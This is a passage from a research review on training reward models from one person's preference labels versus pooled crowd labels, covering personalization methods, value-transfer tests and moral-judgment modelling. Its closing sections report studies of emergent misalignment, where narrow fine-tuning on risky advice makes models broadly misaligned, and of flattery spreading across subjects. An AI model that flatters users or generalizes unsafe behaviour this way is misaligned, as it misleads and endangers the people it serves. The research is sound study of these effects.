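Researchers have reused the TL;DR data several times, but usually with groups of annotators or only a small part of each person's labels. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) divided 21 annotators into two groups with apparently similar preferences and trained a reward model for each. The group models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a single model trained on everyone. Random guessing would score 50%, so none of the models had learned much about anyone's preferences.

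The groups may not reflect real differences in taste, either. The researchers represented each annotator as a list of 16 numbers learned from their choices, and grouped people whose lists were similar. The strongest similarity they mention is 0.45, on a scale from −1 (the lists point in opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). With random lists, about 15 of the 210 pairs of annotators would have a similarity at least that far from zero.

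*One Adapts to Any* (2026) used data from 40 TL;DR annotators who had each labeled about 3,750 pairs, enough for a serious test of individual reward models. But it studied personalization from limited feedback, so it trained on only 100 or 150 pairs from some people and 50 from the rest. *PerSPL* (2026) also assumes that each person supplies few labels, and supplements them with a shared pool of unlabeled responses. Its average accuracy was higher than that of seven other methods on four benchmarks, including real choices from TL;DR and Chatbot Arena. These results support sharing data when each person has labeled little, but they don't show how well a model could do with thousands of labels from one person.

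Other recent work still relies on simulated users, and the results depend heavily on how researchers construct those users. Dong and colleagues' pooled model predicted 74% of choices on PersonalLLM, but *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that pooled models did no better than guessing on the same benchmark. That study used smaller models, and its simulated users each combined several reward models in a different way. A researcher can make personalization look more or less valuable by choosing how much the simulated users disagree.

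In a speed test by Wang and colleagues, training separately for each user took six to ten times as long as their own method. They also warn that a model adapted to one person's limited feedback can overfit, memorizing the examples and doing poorly on new ones.

Predicting what people think of personalized answers is hard even with a pool of trained annotators. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on human ratings of such answers reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The paper suggests that the person receiving a personalized answer should ideally judge it, and leaves reward models for individual users to future work.

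Pooled training can also improve, so one-person models should be compared with strong crowd-trained ones. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to labels from unreliable ones. On MultiPref, this raised one model's win rate on AlpacaEval, an automated chatbot benchmark, from 39.3% with standard DPO to 44.4%, and another's from 26.4% to 28.8%. Those scores measure general appeal, not how well a model suits a particular person. A single reliability estimate could also give a careful annotator with unusual tastes the same low weight as a careless one.

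### The comparison still missing

None of these studies compares a model trained on one real person's labels with a model trained on the same number of labels from a crowd. Dong and colleagues come closest, but they don't say clearly whether their label counts are per person or in total.

For TL;DR, the largest count, 35,000, must be the total for all five people. If each had made 35,000 comparisons, they would have made 175,000 together, but the whole dataset has only about 179,000, and the 40 annotators in *One Adapts to Any* made about 150,000 of those. If the five contributed equally, each individual model learned from about 7,000 labels, while the pooled model may have learned from all 35,000.

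That would make the tie more favorable to individual training than it looks, because the individual models would have reached 62% with about 7,000 labels each, while the pooled model reached 60% with 10,000 labels and 64% with 35,000. A label from the person being predicted may therefore be somewhat more useful than one from a mixture of five people. But this depends on a guess about how the researchers divided the data, and a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The pool was also small, and about a fifth of its labels came from the person whose choices the model had to predict.

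The InstructGPT result also suggests that the advantage would be modest. Its reward models were less than three percentage points more accurate at predicting the choices of the labelers they were trained on than the choices of other labelers. That gap could be larger for a model trained on one person, or for questions on which people disagree more than they do about how well a response follows instructions.

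The TL;DR data could already support a matched test. For each of the 40 annotators, a researcher could train one reward model on 3,000 of that person's labels and another on 3,000 labels from the other 39, then test both on the person's remaining labels. An average annotator would have about 750 left, enough to measure each model's accuracy to within about 3.5 percentage points. Pooling the results for all 40 annotators would reduce the margin of error to about half a point.

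This would still test only reward models, and only on summaries. To find out whether people prefer a chatbot trained on their own labels, researchers would have to tune one for each person and run a blind comparison like Branwen's, with more trials. His 210 comparisons were enough to reliably detect a win rate of about 60%, but not a lower one. Detecting a win rate of 55% would take about 800 comparisons per person, or nearly nine hours of listening at the pace of his final test.

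## How can a model learn one person from a few comparisons?

Few people would rate more than 7,000 pairs, as Branwen did, to get a model that suits them. The average PRISM participant in one recent experiment had only about six conversations with chatbots. A reward model trained only on so few choices would overfit.

In the earlier example with 100 weights, an individual model needed about 320 labels to beat a crowd model, even though the person differed from the average on only five weights. If the developer knew which five weights to adjust and copied the other 95 from the crowd model, the total squared error after n labels would be about 20/n instead of 400/n, and the personalized model would beat the crowd model after roughly 16 labels.

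Personalization methods aim for this kind of saving by using the individual's own labels only to estimate how that person departs from the crowd.

The possible benefit of learning one person's preferences depends on how much people disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a game in which a system picks a response before or after learning who will judge it. Annotators A and B from earlier pick the short answer with probability 0.9 and 0.2. A system that doesn't know which of them is judging should always give the short answer, which will match their choice 55% of the time. A system that knows can give A the short answer and B the long one, and will match 85% of the time. If A and B had the same preferences, knowing who was judging wouldn't help.

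### A vector for each user

A language model converts every token of a prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, put extra vectors in front of the prompt to represent the user. For user i, these vectors are

eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ,

where e₀ is the same for everyone and oᵢ is that user's personal offset. Training adjusts the vectors and the language model together, using each preference pair twice:

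loss = α·(DPO loss with eᵢ) + (1 − α)·(DPO loss with e₀).

The second term makes e₀ work on its own for people the model has no data about. In another version, each user's vectors are a weighted mixture of 10 or 100 shared vectors, so the model learns only 10 or 100 weights per person.

Li and colleagues first tested the method on ten TL;DR annotators, but replaced their real choices with simulated ones. In the simulation, seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three. Li and colleagues count this as a success because the shortest possible response is best under the simulated rule. A real person who likes brevity would not want an empty summary, but if that person always picked the shorter one, the model could not learn from those choices how short is too short.

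They also used real choices from PRISM. GPT-4o, prompted to play each participant, preferred the personalized model's responses to ordinary DPO's in 62% to 66% of comparisons. That test had only 76 samples from 20 people, and a tie counted as a win for both models, so two equally good models could each score above 50%. Ten of the 20 people were also missing from the training data. For them, the personalized model had only e₀ and a written profile, which ordinary DPO also received. A larger test, with 256 conversation turns from 70 participants, is more persuasive because a version that used no profiles was still preferred 65% of the time.

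A new user has no offset, so unless they supply a written profile, they get a response based on e₀ alone, which reflects what the training users had in common. Learning an offset for the new user would take further training.

### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto and colleagues make it easier to add a new person. Their reward model first computes a list of features φ(y) for each response y, and then multiplies each feature by a personal weight:

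r_u(y) = w_u·φ(y) = w_u,₁φ₁(y) + w_u,₂φ₂(y) + …

The model learns the features and the weights together from many people's labels, each marked with who gave it. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights change. Under the Bradley–Terry model, fitting those weights is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that is quick and reliable.

Suppose there are two features, frankness about risk and length, and the average person's weights on them are 1 and 0.5. A new user compares three pairs of answers about lending a friend $2,000:

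| The answer the user chose was | Chosen minus rejected (frankness, length) | Chance of this choice under average weights |
|---|---|---|
| Franker, same length | (1, 0) | 73% |
| Equally frank, shorter | (0, −1) | 38% |
| Franker and shorter | (1, −1) | 62% |

One step of training moves the weights toward each of these differences, in proportion to the chance the model had given to the opposite choice. With a step size of 1, the new weights are

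(1, 0.5) + 0.27·(1, 0) + 0.62·(0, −1) + 0.38·(1, −1) = (1.65, −0.50).

After three choices, the model has switched from favoring long answers to favoring short ones. The second choice changed the weights most because the average weights predicted it worst.

If training continued, the weights would keep growing, because none of the three choices contradicts the others. The model would approach certainty that this person always rejects the longer of two equally frank answers, having seen only one such pair. A common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the crowd's weights. With a penalty of half the squared distance, the best fit is (1.38, −0.14). The stopping rule and the penalty make a large difference to what the model predicts:

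| How the weights were set | Weights (frankness, length) | Chance of picking an equally frank answer that is one unit longer |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | (1.00, 0.50) | 62% |
| Best fit with penalty | (1.38, −0.14) | 46% |
| One training step | (1.65, −0.50) | 38% |
| Training without limit | Growing indefinitely | Near 0% |

Three labels are too few to determine which of these predictions is right. The developer has to choose the step size or penalty by checking what works for other people, so other people's data affects even the size of the personal adjustment.

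The features also limit what the model can learn. If this user had been choosing the kinder answer, and neither feature measured kindness, the model would attribute the choices to frankness and length, no matter how many more labels the user provided.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses, with about 61,000 training pairs. They simulated users who either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, which allowed 8,192 different users. The reward model wasn't given these properties and had to learn its own features. With ten labels from each of 500 new users, a version with 32 features predicted about 70% of their choices. It adapted well with thirty labels per user, and more labels helped only slightly.

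In another experiment, refitting the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each new user did no better than leaving the model alone. Refitting should have helped if the pooled model had learned suitable features. But when half the users like adverbs and half dislike them, for example, keeping track of adverbs does not help a pooled model predict their choices. Information about who gave each label therefore has to be available while the features are being learned, not just when a new user arrives.

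Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o were also prompted with ten of each user's choices and predicted the rest no better than chance. Both models date from 2024, so current ones might do better. The users were also unusually hard to predict because they chose responses based on adverbs. Hardly anyone does that, so a language model's knowledge of ordinary people would not help.

In a test closer to real preferences, existing reward models served as the users, and the method learned each one's preferences from 50 labels. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. This test also favored personalization, because the researchers kept only pairs on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority.

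### Who should supply the shared part?

The same paper derives a bound on how far a reward model's error on its training labels can be from its error on the whole population. For m people who supply n labels each, the bound depends mainly on

(W/n + B)/m,

where W is how much the error varies among one person's choices and B is how much the average error varies between people. More labels per person shrink only the W term. If W is 0.1 and B is 0.01, then 6,500 labels from one person give about 0.01, while 65 labels from each of 100 people give about 0.0001.

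By this measure, one annotator is the worst source of shared features, and the bound is smallest when every label comes from a different person. In practice, a method that learns personal weights needs several labels from each person, since a single choice shows very little about how their preferences relate to each other. The bound also applies to predictions about people in general, so differences between people don't matter if the model only has to predict the choices of the annotator who trained it.

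### Learning where to start

In the worked example, one training step from the average person's weights happened to give a sensible result. *One Adapts to Any* trains a reward model so that such a step is likely to work. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model practices adapting to many small tasks, in this case one for each person.

1. The method takes a tenth of a person's training pairs and makes one step from the shared starting weights w₀, which gives w_u = w₀ − α·∇L(w₀), where L is the Bradley–Terry loss on those pairs and α is the step size.
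2. It measures how well w_u predicts the person's other training pairs.
3. It adjusts w₀ and the shared features to reduce that second error, and repeats the process with other people. People whose choices are still hard to predict count for more.

The experiments used real choices by 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 TL;DR annotators. On PRISM, a pooled model predicted 64.4% of choices correctly. Training each person's weights independently, without meta-learning, reduced accuracy to 63.1%. With meta-learning, accuracy was 64.9%. Most of the other personalization methods tested also did about as well as the pooled model on PRISM, or slightly worse.

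The reward model combined only two shared features, and adding more brought no noticeable gain. People's preferences in these datasets may vary mainly in one or two ways, or they may vary in many ways but a few labels per person aren't enough to estimate more than two weights. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

For the 10% of PRISM participants whose choices the method predicted worst, it was right only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of them may have had unusual preferences. But when each person has only a few test choices, the method's accuracy will be very low for some people just by chance.

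### Inferring a person without retraining

Variational preference learning (VPL) avoids fitting new weights for each user. A network called an encoder takes in a user's preference pairs and produces a short code z, and the reward model uses z to adjust its scores. More precisely, the encoder outputs a bell curve of plausible codes, with a mean μ and a variance. Training maximizes

average log P(chosen response | z) − β·D(encoder's curve, standard curve),

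where D measures how far the encoder's curve is from a standard bell curve that is the same for everyone. This penalty discourages the encoder from memorizing individual choices.

The penalty can also make training fail by turning the personalized model into a pooled one. If the encoder outputs the standard curve for every user, D is zero, and the reward model can still do fairly well by predicting what most people prefer. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this happens when users have complex preferences and the reward model is powerful enough to predict most choices without the code.

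They detected the failure by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's pairs, which creates an imaginary user with exactly opposite preferences. A failed encoder gave both users the same code. A working one gave them means of opposite sign and nearly equal variances. Kim and Kim then made this mirror pattern part of the training. They added the loss

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η·½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)),

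where ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, η sets the balance between the two parts, and cos is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. The loss is zero when the means are opposite and the log-variances point the same way. They also allowed more complicated curves than a bell, and let the model vary how strongly the code affects its scores.

Their hardest test had four types of simulated user. Each type chose responses by GPT-4's ratings of a different quality: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, or how well the response followed instructions. Wang and colleagues, whose own method comes next, later ran the same methods on smaller language models. The table shows how often each method predicted the users' choices, with results from Kim and Kim for the two larger models and from Wang and colleagues for the two smaller ones.

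| Language model | Pooled | VPL | With swap guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 58.5% | 58.6% | 59.2% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 58.4% | 57.7% | 58.8% |

Swap guidance gained almost five percentage points over pooled training in Kim and Kim's tests, but less than one point in later tests. The smaller models may explain the smaller gain, or the method may need careful tuning.

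Preventing the failure isn't enough to improve predictions, either. On a simpler dataset with two types of user, ordinary VPL produced codes that differed between users at one setting of β, but the codes didn't help predict those users' choices. Its accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter model was 62.7%, against 62.6% for the pooled model.

### Does the model use the labels?

The easiest way to personalize a reward model is to put a user's past comparisons in its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models trained with such prompts use the labels showing which response the user chose. They swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the prompt and left everything else the same. A model that used the labels should often have reversed its predictions, but about 86% of the initially correct predictions stayed the same.

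The models did use the examples. On a dataset with two types of user, adding past comparisons raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new data was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as identifying a user by the questions that user had asked. A personalized reward model can therefore respond to a user's history without learning what the user prefers.

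Their alternative, a form of test-time training, changes some of the model's parameters for each user. For every past comparison, the method takes the model's internal activations at the end of the chosen response, k⁺, and at the end of the rejected one, k⁻. It then changes the score of a new response with activations k in proportion to

Σᵢ (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻)·k.

A response gains points for resembling the ones the user chose and loses points for resembling the ones they rejected. In the worked example, the three differences add up to (2, −2), so the method would favor frank, short answers. The sum counts every choice equally, whereas logistic regression would give less weight to choices the model already predicted. Updating the parameters takes a single pass through the model, with no separate training run for the user.

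Reversing every label reverses the sum. The paper proves that this exactly reverses the personal adjustment in a simplified version of the model. In the full model, reversing the labels changed 78% of initially correct predictions, compared with 14% for prompting.

The method was also the most accurate in all six tests, which combined three datasets with two language models and used only simulated users. It beat the best alternative by 3.9 percentage points on average. On the dataset with four types of user, it correctly predicted 64.0% of choices with the smaller language model and 64.6% with the larger.

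### What a few choices leave out

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove that one quick adaptation method makes wrong predictions for some people even with unlimited labels. The method uses a simple version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It averages the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses, then converts that average into a prediction with a fixed linear formula.

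A linear formula that is right for weak preferences underestimates strong ones. Suppose people compare answers that differ only in bullet points. Someone who gives bullets a weight of 1 picks the bulleted answer 73% of the time, so its share of wins minus its share of losses is 0.46. Someone with a weight of 4 picks it 98% of the time, for a difference of 0.96. The second weight is four times the first, but the difference is only about twice as large. A linear formula that is right for the first person would therefore give the second a weight of 2.1 and predict that they pick bullets 89% of the time. With several features, the formula would shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, so the model could get the person's choice wrong when two preferences conflict.

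Sun and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough for this kind of adaptation, and propose also recording how long each choice takes, as Echenique and colleagues did for pooled data. But their proof covers only a transformer with one simplified layer. If the features are known and the person follows the Bradley–Terry model, logistic regression recovers the right weights from enough choices, without response times. The proof therefore shows that a model can take shortcuts when it adapts, but it doesn't show that choices contain too little information.

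A person can also provide more information per example by writing something. DITTO, a method from 2024, learns from fewer than ten texts written by one person. It treats each text as better than the model's own attempts at the same task, which turns a few demonstrations into many preference pairs. DITTO is closer to single-annotator training than the other methods here in that it doesn't need other people's labels to work out how users differ. But it has to start from an existing language model, and if that model has been through pooled training, it retains the crowd's preferences.

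### How much of the model comes from the person?

The results in *One Adapts to Any* roughly show how much an individual's labels contribute when the annotators are real people. The table starts with an existing reward model, then adds training on the pooled labels, and then the paper's personalization method. The two TL;DR rows differ in how many pairs each annotator in the training group supplied.

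| Dataset | Existing reward model | Pooled training | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 59.5% | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| TL;DR, 100 pairs per person | 62.6% | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| TL;DR, 150 pairs per person | 62.6% | 68.1% | 69.3% |

Pooled training accounts for most of the improvement over the existing reward model, and personalization for only 9% to 18% of it. The existing model had already learned from other people's preferences, so each person's own data accounts for an even smaller share of the finished model's accuracy. The paper's best results are somewhat higher, at 65.3% on PRISM and 69.7% on TL;DR, but that version used a newer reward model than most of the methods it was compared with.

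The method used few labels from each person and could adjust only two weights, so its results don't show that a model can learn little from one person's labels. A reward model trained on thousands of one person's labels could learn preferences that no combination of the crowd's features would express.

A personalized model is therefore weak evidence about single-annotator training. Suppose that after the three choices about the loan, the model also favors frank answers about the risks of surgery. It could have learned to link the two topics from the crowd, if people who like frankness about money usually like it about medicine and the model has learned a single feature for both. A model trained on one person's labels would have to learn that link from the person's other choices or from pretraining.

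To measure how much a person's own comparisons help, a researcher could adapt the same model to a stranger's comparisons instead. If it then predicted the person's choices almost as well, its success would have little to do with that individual. Comparing the adapted model with a pooled model doesn't fully answer this question, because adaptation could help just by teaching the model about the kind of prompts and responses in the dataset.

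## Does the model learn the person's values or only their tastes?

A reward model can predict nearly all of someone's choices without learning what that person cares about. Developers usually test it on labels they kept out of training, but those labels come from the same kind of prompts and responses as the rest. If answers that admit uncertainty tended to be short in the training pairs, they will tend to be short in the test pairs too, so a model that learned to reward short answers will score as well as one that learned to reward candor.

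Value transfer means the model acts on what the person cares about even in situations they never rated. To test for it, a researcher needs cases where the person's values and tastes lead to different choices.

### Three explanations for forty choices

Suppose a person compares 40 pairs of answers to medical questions, such as whether a new drug will help their back pain. The answer they pick each time says that the evidence is mixed, has a modest tone and fits in a short paragraph. The other answer promises a result, has a confident tone and includes a long list of treatments. The person may value honesty about uncertainty, but they may just like a modest tone or dislike long lists.

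Suppose the reward model has a weight for each explanation: h for honesty, m for modesty and s for the absence of a long list. Because the two answers always differ in all three ways, the predicted chance of every choice is σ(h + m + s), and the labels determine only the sum of the weights. If the sum is 3, the model predicts each choice with 95% confidence, whether h is 3 and the others are 0, s is 3 and the others are 0, or all three are 1. Another 4,000 pairs of the same kind wouldn't show how the sum is divided.

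Training still settles on one division of the points. If the weights start at zero and the model represents all three features with numbers of the same size, each training step raises the weights equally, and each feature ends up with 1 point. If the pretrained model instead represents long lists with numbers twice as large, the weight on lists grows twice as fast, and each unit of that weight changes the score twice as much. Lists then receive 2 of the 3 points, while honesty and modesty get half a point each. A real reward model could easily have such a bias, because it can recognize a list from the layout alone but needs some knowledge of the evidence to recognize honesty about uncertainty.

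The researcher can separate the explanations with four new kinds of pair. The last three columns give the choice that each explanation predicts.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Values honesty | Likes modesty | Dislikes lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The trials disagree. Nobody knows if it will work for you." | "I'm no doctor, but I believe this will fix your back." | A | B | Either |
| 2 | A long list of what researchers don't know | A short paragraph that leaves out the doubts, in the same tone | A | Either | B |
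| 3 | A modest answer with a long list | A blunt answer in a short paragraph, equally frank about the doubts | Either | A | B |
| 4 | "No, antibiotics don't cure colds." | "Antibiotics probably don't cure colds, but I can't be sure." | A | B | Either |

The fourth kind of pair is especially useful because the original 40 questions all had uncertain answers, so the honest response was always the hedged one. When the evidence is settled, the honest response is a firm one, and a person who still picks the hedged response probably likes how hedging sounds.

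If one explanation accounts for all 3 points, someone who values honesty is 20 times as likely to choose A in the first kind of pair as someone who likes modesty, but only 1.9 times as likely as someone who dislikes lists, who would choose at random. Five questions of each kind, or 20 pairs in all, would therefore usually be enough to identify a single motive. Someone who cares equally about all three would split evenly on every kind of pair. Someone with no opinion would too, but would be very unlikely to have picked the hedged answer 40 times in a row.

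The researcher should keep these new pairs out of training so that the reward model's choices on them show what it learned from the first 40 pairs. The person's choices on the same pairs show what the person cares about. If the person prefers a firm answer about antibiotics and the model prefers the hedged one, the person holds the value but the model didn't learn it.

### Tests beyond held-out labels

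Testing the model on a subject that the person never rated, such as tax advice, can reveal whether it learned something broader than medical details. *PersRM-R1* (2025) found that a reward model for individual preferences did well on genres of writing missing from its training data, and interprets this as evidence that the model had learned underlying principles of a person's preferences. But tastes also carry over between subjects. Someone who likes a modest tone in medical answers may well like it in tax advice, so a model that had learned only that taste would pass. A stronger test combines the new subject with the four kinds of pair above. For example, one tax answer could say bluntly that the law is unclear, while the other promises a refund in a modest tone.

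Reward models may follow a person's style preferences more readily than their values. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six reward models and prompted language models a user profile that combined a real person's answers to the World Values Survey with four assigned style preferences. The models then chose between a response that matched the user's values but not their preferred style and one that matched the style but fit the values less well. On average, they picked the style match about two-thirds of the time, 33 percentage points more often than the other response. The profiles contained around 200 statements about values and only four about style, but the bias remained when the researchers used four of each.

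Nobody had told the models whether style or values should take priority, so choosing the style match wasn't necessarily a mistake. The models also read a description of the user instead of learning from the user's choices. The result is a reason to test for conflicts between style and values, but it doesn't show how often a model trained on one person would resolve them wrongly. The benchmark treats a confident or hesitant manner as style. A researcher who did the same in the medical example would have assumed that manner reflects taste and not values, which is the point in question.

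Researchers can also check whether style alone predicts the labels. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trained simple classifiers that saw only stylistic features of the responses, and found that they couldn't reliably identify the preferred one. It then paraphrased the responses and checked whether reward models still made the same choices. In the original 40 medical pairs, a classifier that only counted list items would have been right every time, so running this check would have shown the researcher that the labels couldn't reveal a value.

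A person might also reject a preference their own choices reveal. For example, someone may like a modest tone but decide, on reflection, that a medical chatbot shouldn't give up accuracy for it. To test for this, a researcher could show the person a choice the model made in a situation the person never rated, along with the rule behind it and the best argument against it, then ask a few days later whether they still agree with the choice. People may approve of almost any sensible choice, so the test should also include choices from a model trained on a stranger's labels, without revealing which model made each one.

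Asking people to confirm a choice right away isn't enough. In the larger kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, a window after every choice showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They changed their answers less than 2% of the time on the repeated comparisons, even though they departed from their usual choice far more often than that on the contested ones. The window may have helped people correct wrong clicks, but they rarely used it to change their minds.

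A language model is a poor substitute for the person here. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, judges such as GPT-5.4 matched human ratings of personalized answers about as weakly as trained reward models did. Even the person may not have a settled answer. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which interviewed members of the public about kidney allocation, questions whether people have the stable, well-defined moral preferences that AI models of moral decisions assume. If the person has no such preferences, reflection may create a value they didn't hold when they labeled the pairs.

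### Predicting one person's moral judgments

Moral dilemmas are a more direct way to study individual values than ordinary chatbot answers, because style plays little part in them. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They fitted a separate model to each of 1.3 million visitors. Each model had 23 weights, for features such as the number of pregnant women or whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and converted differences in score into probabilities much as the Bradley–Terry model does. The average visitor made only about 14 choices, fewer than the number of weights, so many different sets of weights could fit the same visitor's choices equally well, as in the medical example.

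Neither of the paper's accuracy figures shows how well a model predicts a real individual. The 98.2% is how often a quick summary of all 1.3 million models picked the same outcome as a vote among them. The 84.3%, based on 30 choices per person, comes from a simulation and measures how often the models predicted the winner of a vote among 20 simulated people. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes the accuracy of the individual models as low, because each visitor made so few comparisons.

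In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used eight of each real visitor's choices to predict the other five. In their model, people's weights vary around a group average, and the model learned which weights tend to go together. It predicted choices better than a model that treated each visitor separately.

Correlations between people's weights let the model estimate values that a person hasn't revealed. Suppose people's weights on infants and pregnant women have a correlation of 0.8 and the same standard deviation. If a visitor's weight on infants is 2 standard deviations above average, the best guess for their weight on pregnant women is 1.6 standard deviations above average, even if they never judged a case with a pregnant woman. The typical error is 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1 without any information about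 the person. The guess improves predictions on average, but it relies on patterns in other people's weights.

With hundreds of choices per person, a model can rely much more on the individual. Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to people who had each made between 300 and 600 decisions about kidney allocation. The models' average accuracy was 91% in the smaller study and 89% in the larger one, compared with 50% for guessing. A better baseline is a model fitted to someone else. In the larger study, models of two different people made the same choice in 73.4% of cases, so if their errors were unrelated, a stranger's model would have predicted a participant's choices about 68% of the time. By that estimate, fitting the model to the individual added roughly 20 percentage points, and it could have added little more, given how often people changed their own answers.

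Noothigattu and colleagues describe a similar result from a food charity in Pittsburgh. Many of its staff, volunteers and partner organizations made up to 100 comparisons about who should receive donated food, and models of their choices were about 90% accurate.

These results show that one person's labels can be enough to model their moral choices in a narrow setting. But the researchers had listed the relevant features, such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list, so the models only had to learn how much each one mattered. A reward model comparing two medical answers also has to learn which features the person was responding to. A kidney model can't be tested on a new subject such as self-driving cars, because those questions have none of the features it uses.

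### Predictions across many topics

Language models can make predictions about any subject, but the results are much weaker. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", which are language models prompted to answer as a particular person. The researchers gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic preferences, reasoning and other subjects. The same people then took part in 19 new studies on topics including politics, privacy and fairness, and the researchers compared each person's answers with the twin's.

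Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. Correlation measures how well the method predicts which people will give higher answers than others.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
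| None, with answers from a language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and political party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions, including those facts | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full twins were 0.119 more accurate than random answers. The language model achieved almost 90% of that gain without any personal information, and the demographic facts added about 10%. All the other answers together added less than 2%, which could easily be due to chance.

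More encouragingly, the extra answers raised the correlations by about a third. Correlations can rise even if the twins' answers get no closer to the real ones. Suppose two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both kinds of twins are off by one point for each person, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 explains only about 4% of the variation between people, and correlations were lower still on political questions.

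Most of these results come from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' data, but none did better overall. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality questionnaires. In many tests, the models' predictions stayed close to the population average, so a low average error did not show that they had captured an individual.

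Neither study trained a model on one person's preference pairs, but both show why tests of value transfer need better baselines than random guessing. A model can predict a person's opinions on a new topic fairly well just by predicting what most people think.

### What the pretrained model fills in

A pretrained model has already learned which traits tend to go together, so training it on a few of them may change many others. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them. If so, a person's labels might work partly by selecting a type of character. For example, the 40 hedged medical answers could select a cautious academic, and the model could then adopt that character's views on nuclear power or school discipline.

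The most striking evidence that narrow training can have broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly on one task starts behaving badly on unrelated ones. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised the share of its responses that were misaligned on a general test from 0% to 40.7%.

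Two studies trace this effect to characters in the pretraining data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that pushes the model toward misalignment. The pretraining documents that activated it most strongly contained quotes from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of similar patterns in other models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single patterns produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously aligned models.

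The experiment in Liu, Bhatia and colleagues' *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) is more relevant to single-annotator training because it studied ordinary values and used preference pairs. For each of 49 values, such as those a developer might want a chatbot to have, they selected 4,000 pairs from public datasets in which the chosen response clearly fit the value better. They trained each model on one value with DPO, then used dilemmas to measure how much its support for 66 values had changed.

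Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when applying the two values, measured before training, predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.45 (the highest possible for this kind of measure was about 0.89). The connections between values were also similar in different models. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, an effect that few annotators who reward empathy would intend.

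The breadth of the change also depends on the behavior and the training method. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on examples of either unsafe advice or flattery about one subject, then tested them on others. For each pair of subjects, the results followed roughly the same line across models and most training settings:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(rate on trained subject),

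where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For flattery, α was near 0 and β near 1. A model that flattered users in 80% of its legal answers would therefore do so in about 80% of its financial answers. Unsafe advice usually spread less.

When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three of a model's layers, the choice of layers changed how far unsafe advice spread. The slope β from medical advice to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models while they played a particular character. The new behavior spread more widely if the researchers had first made that character more like the model's default one.

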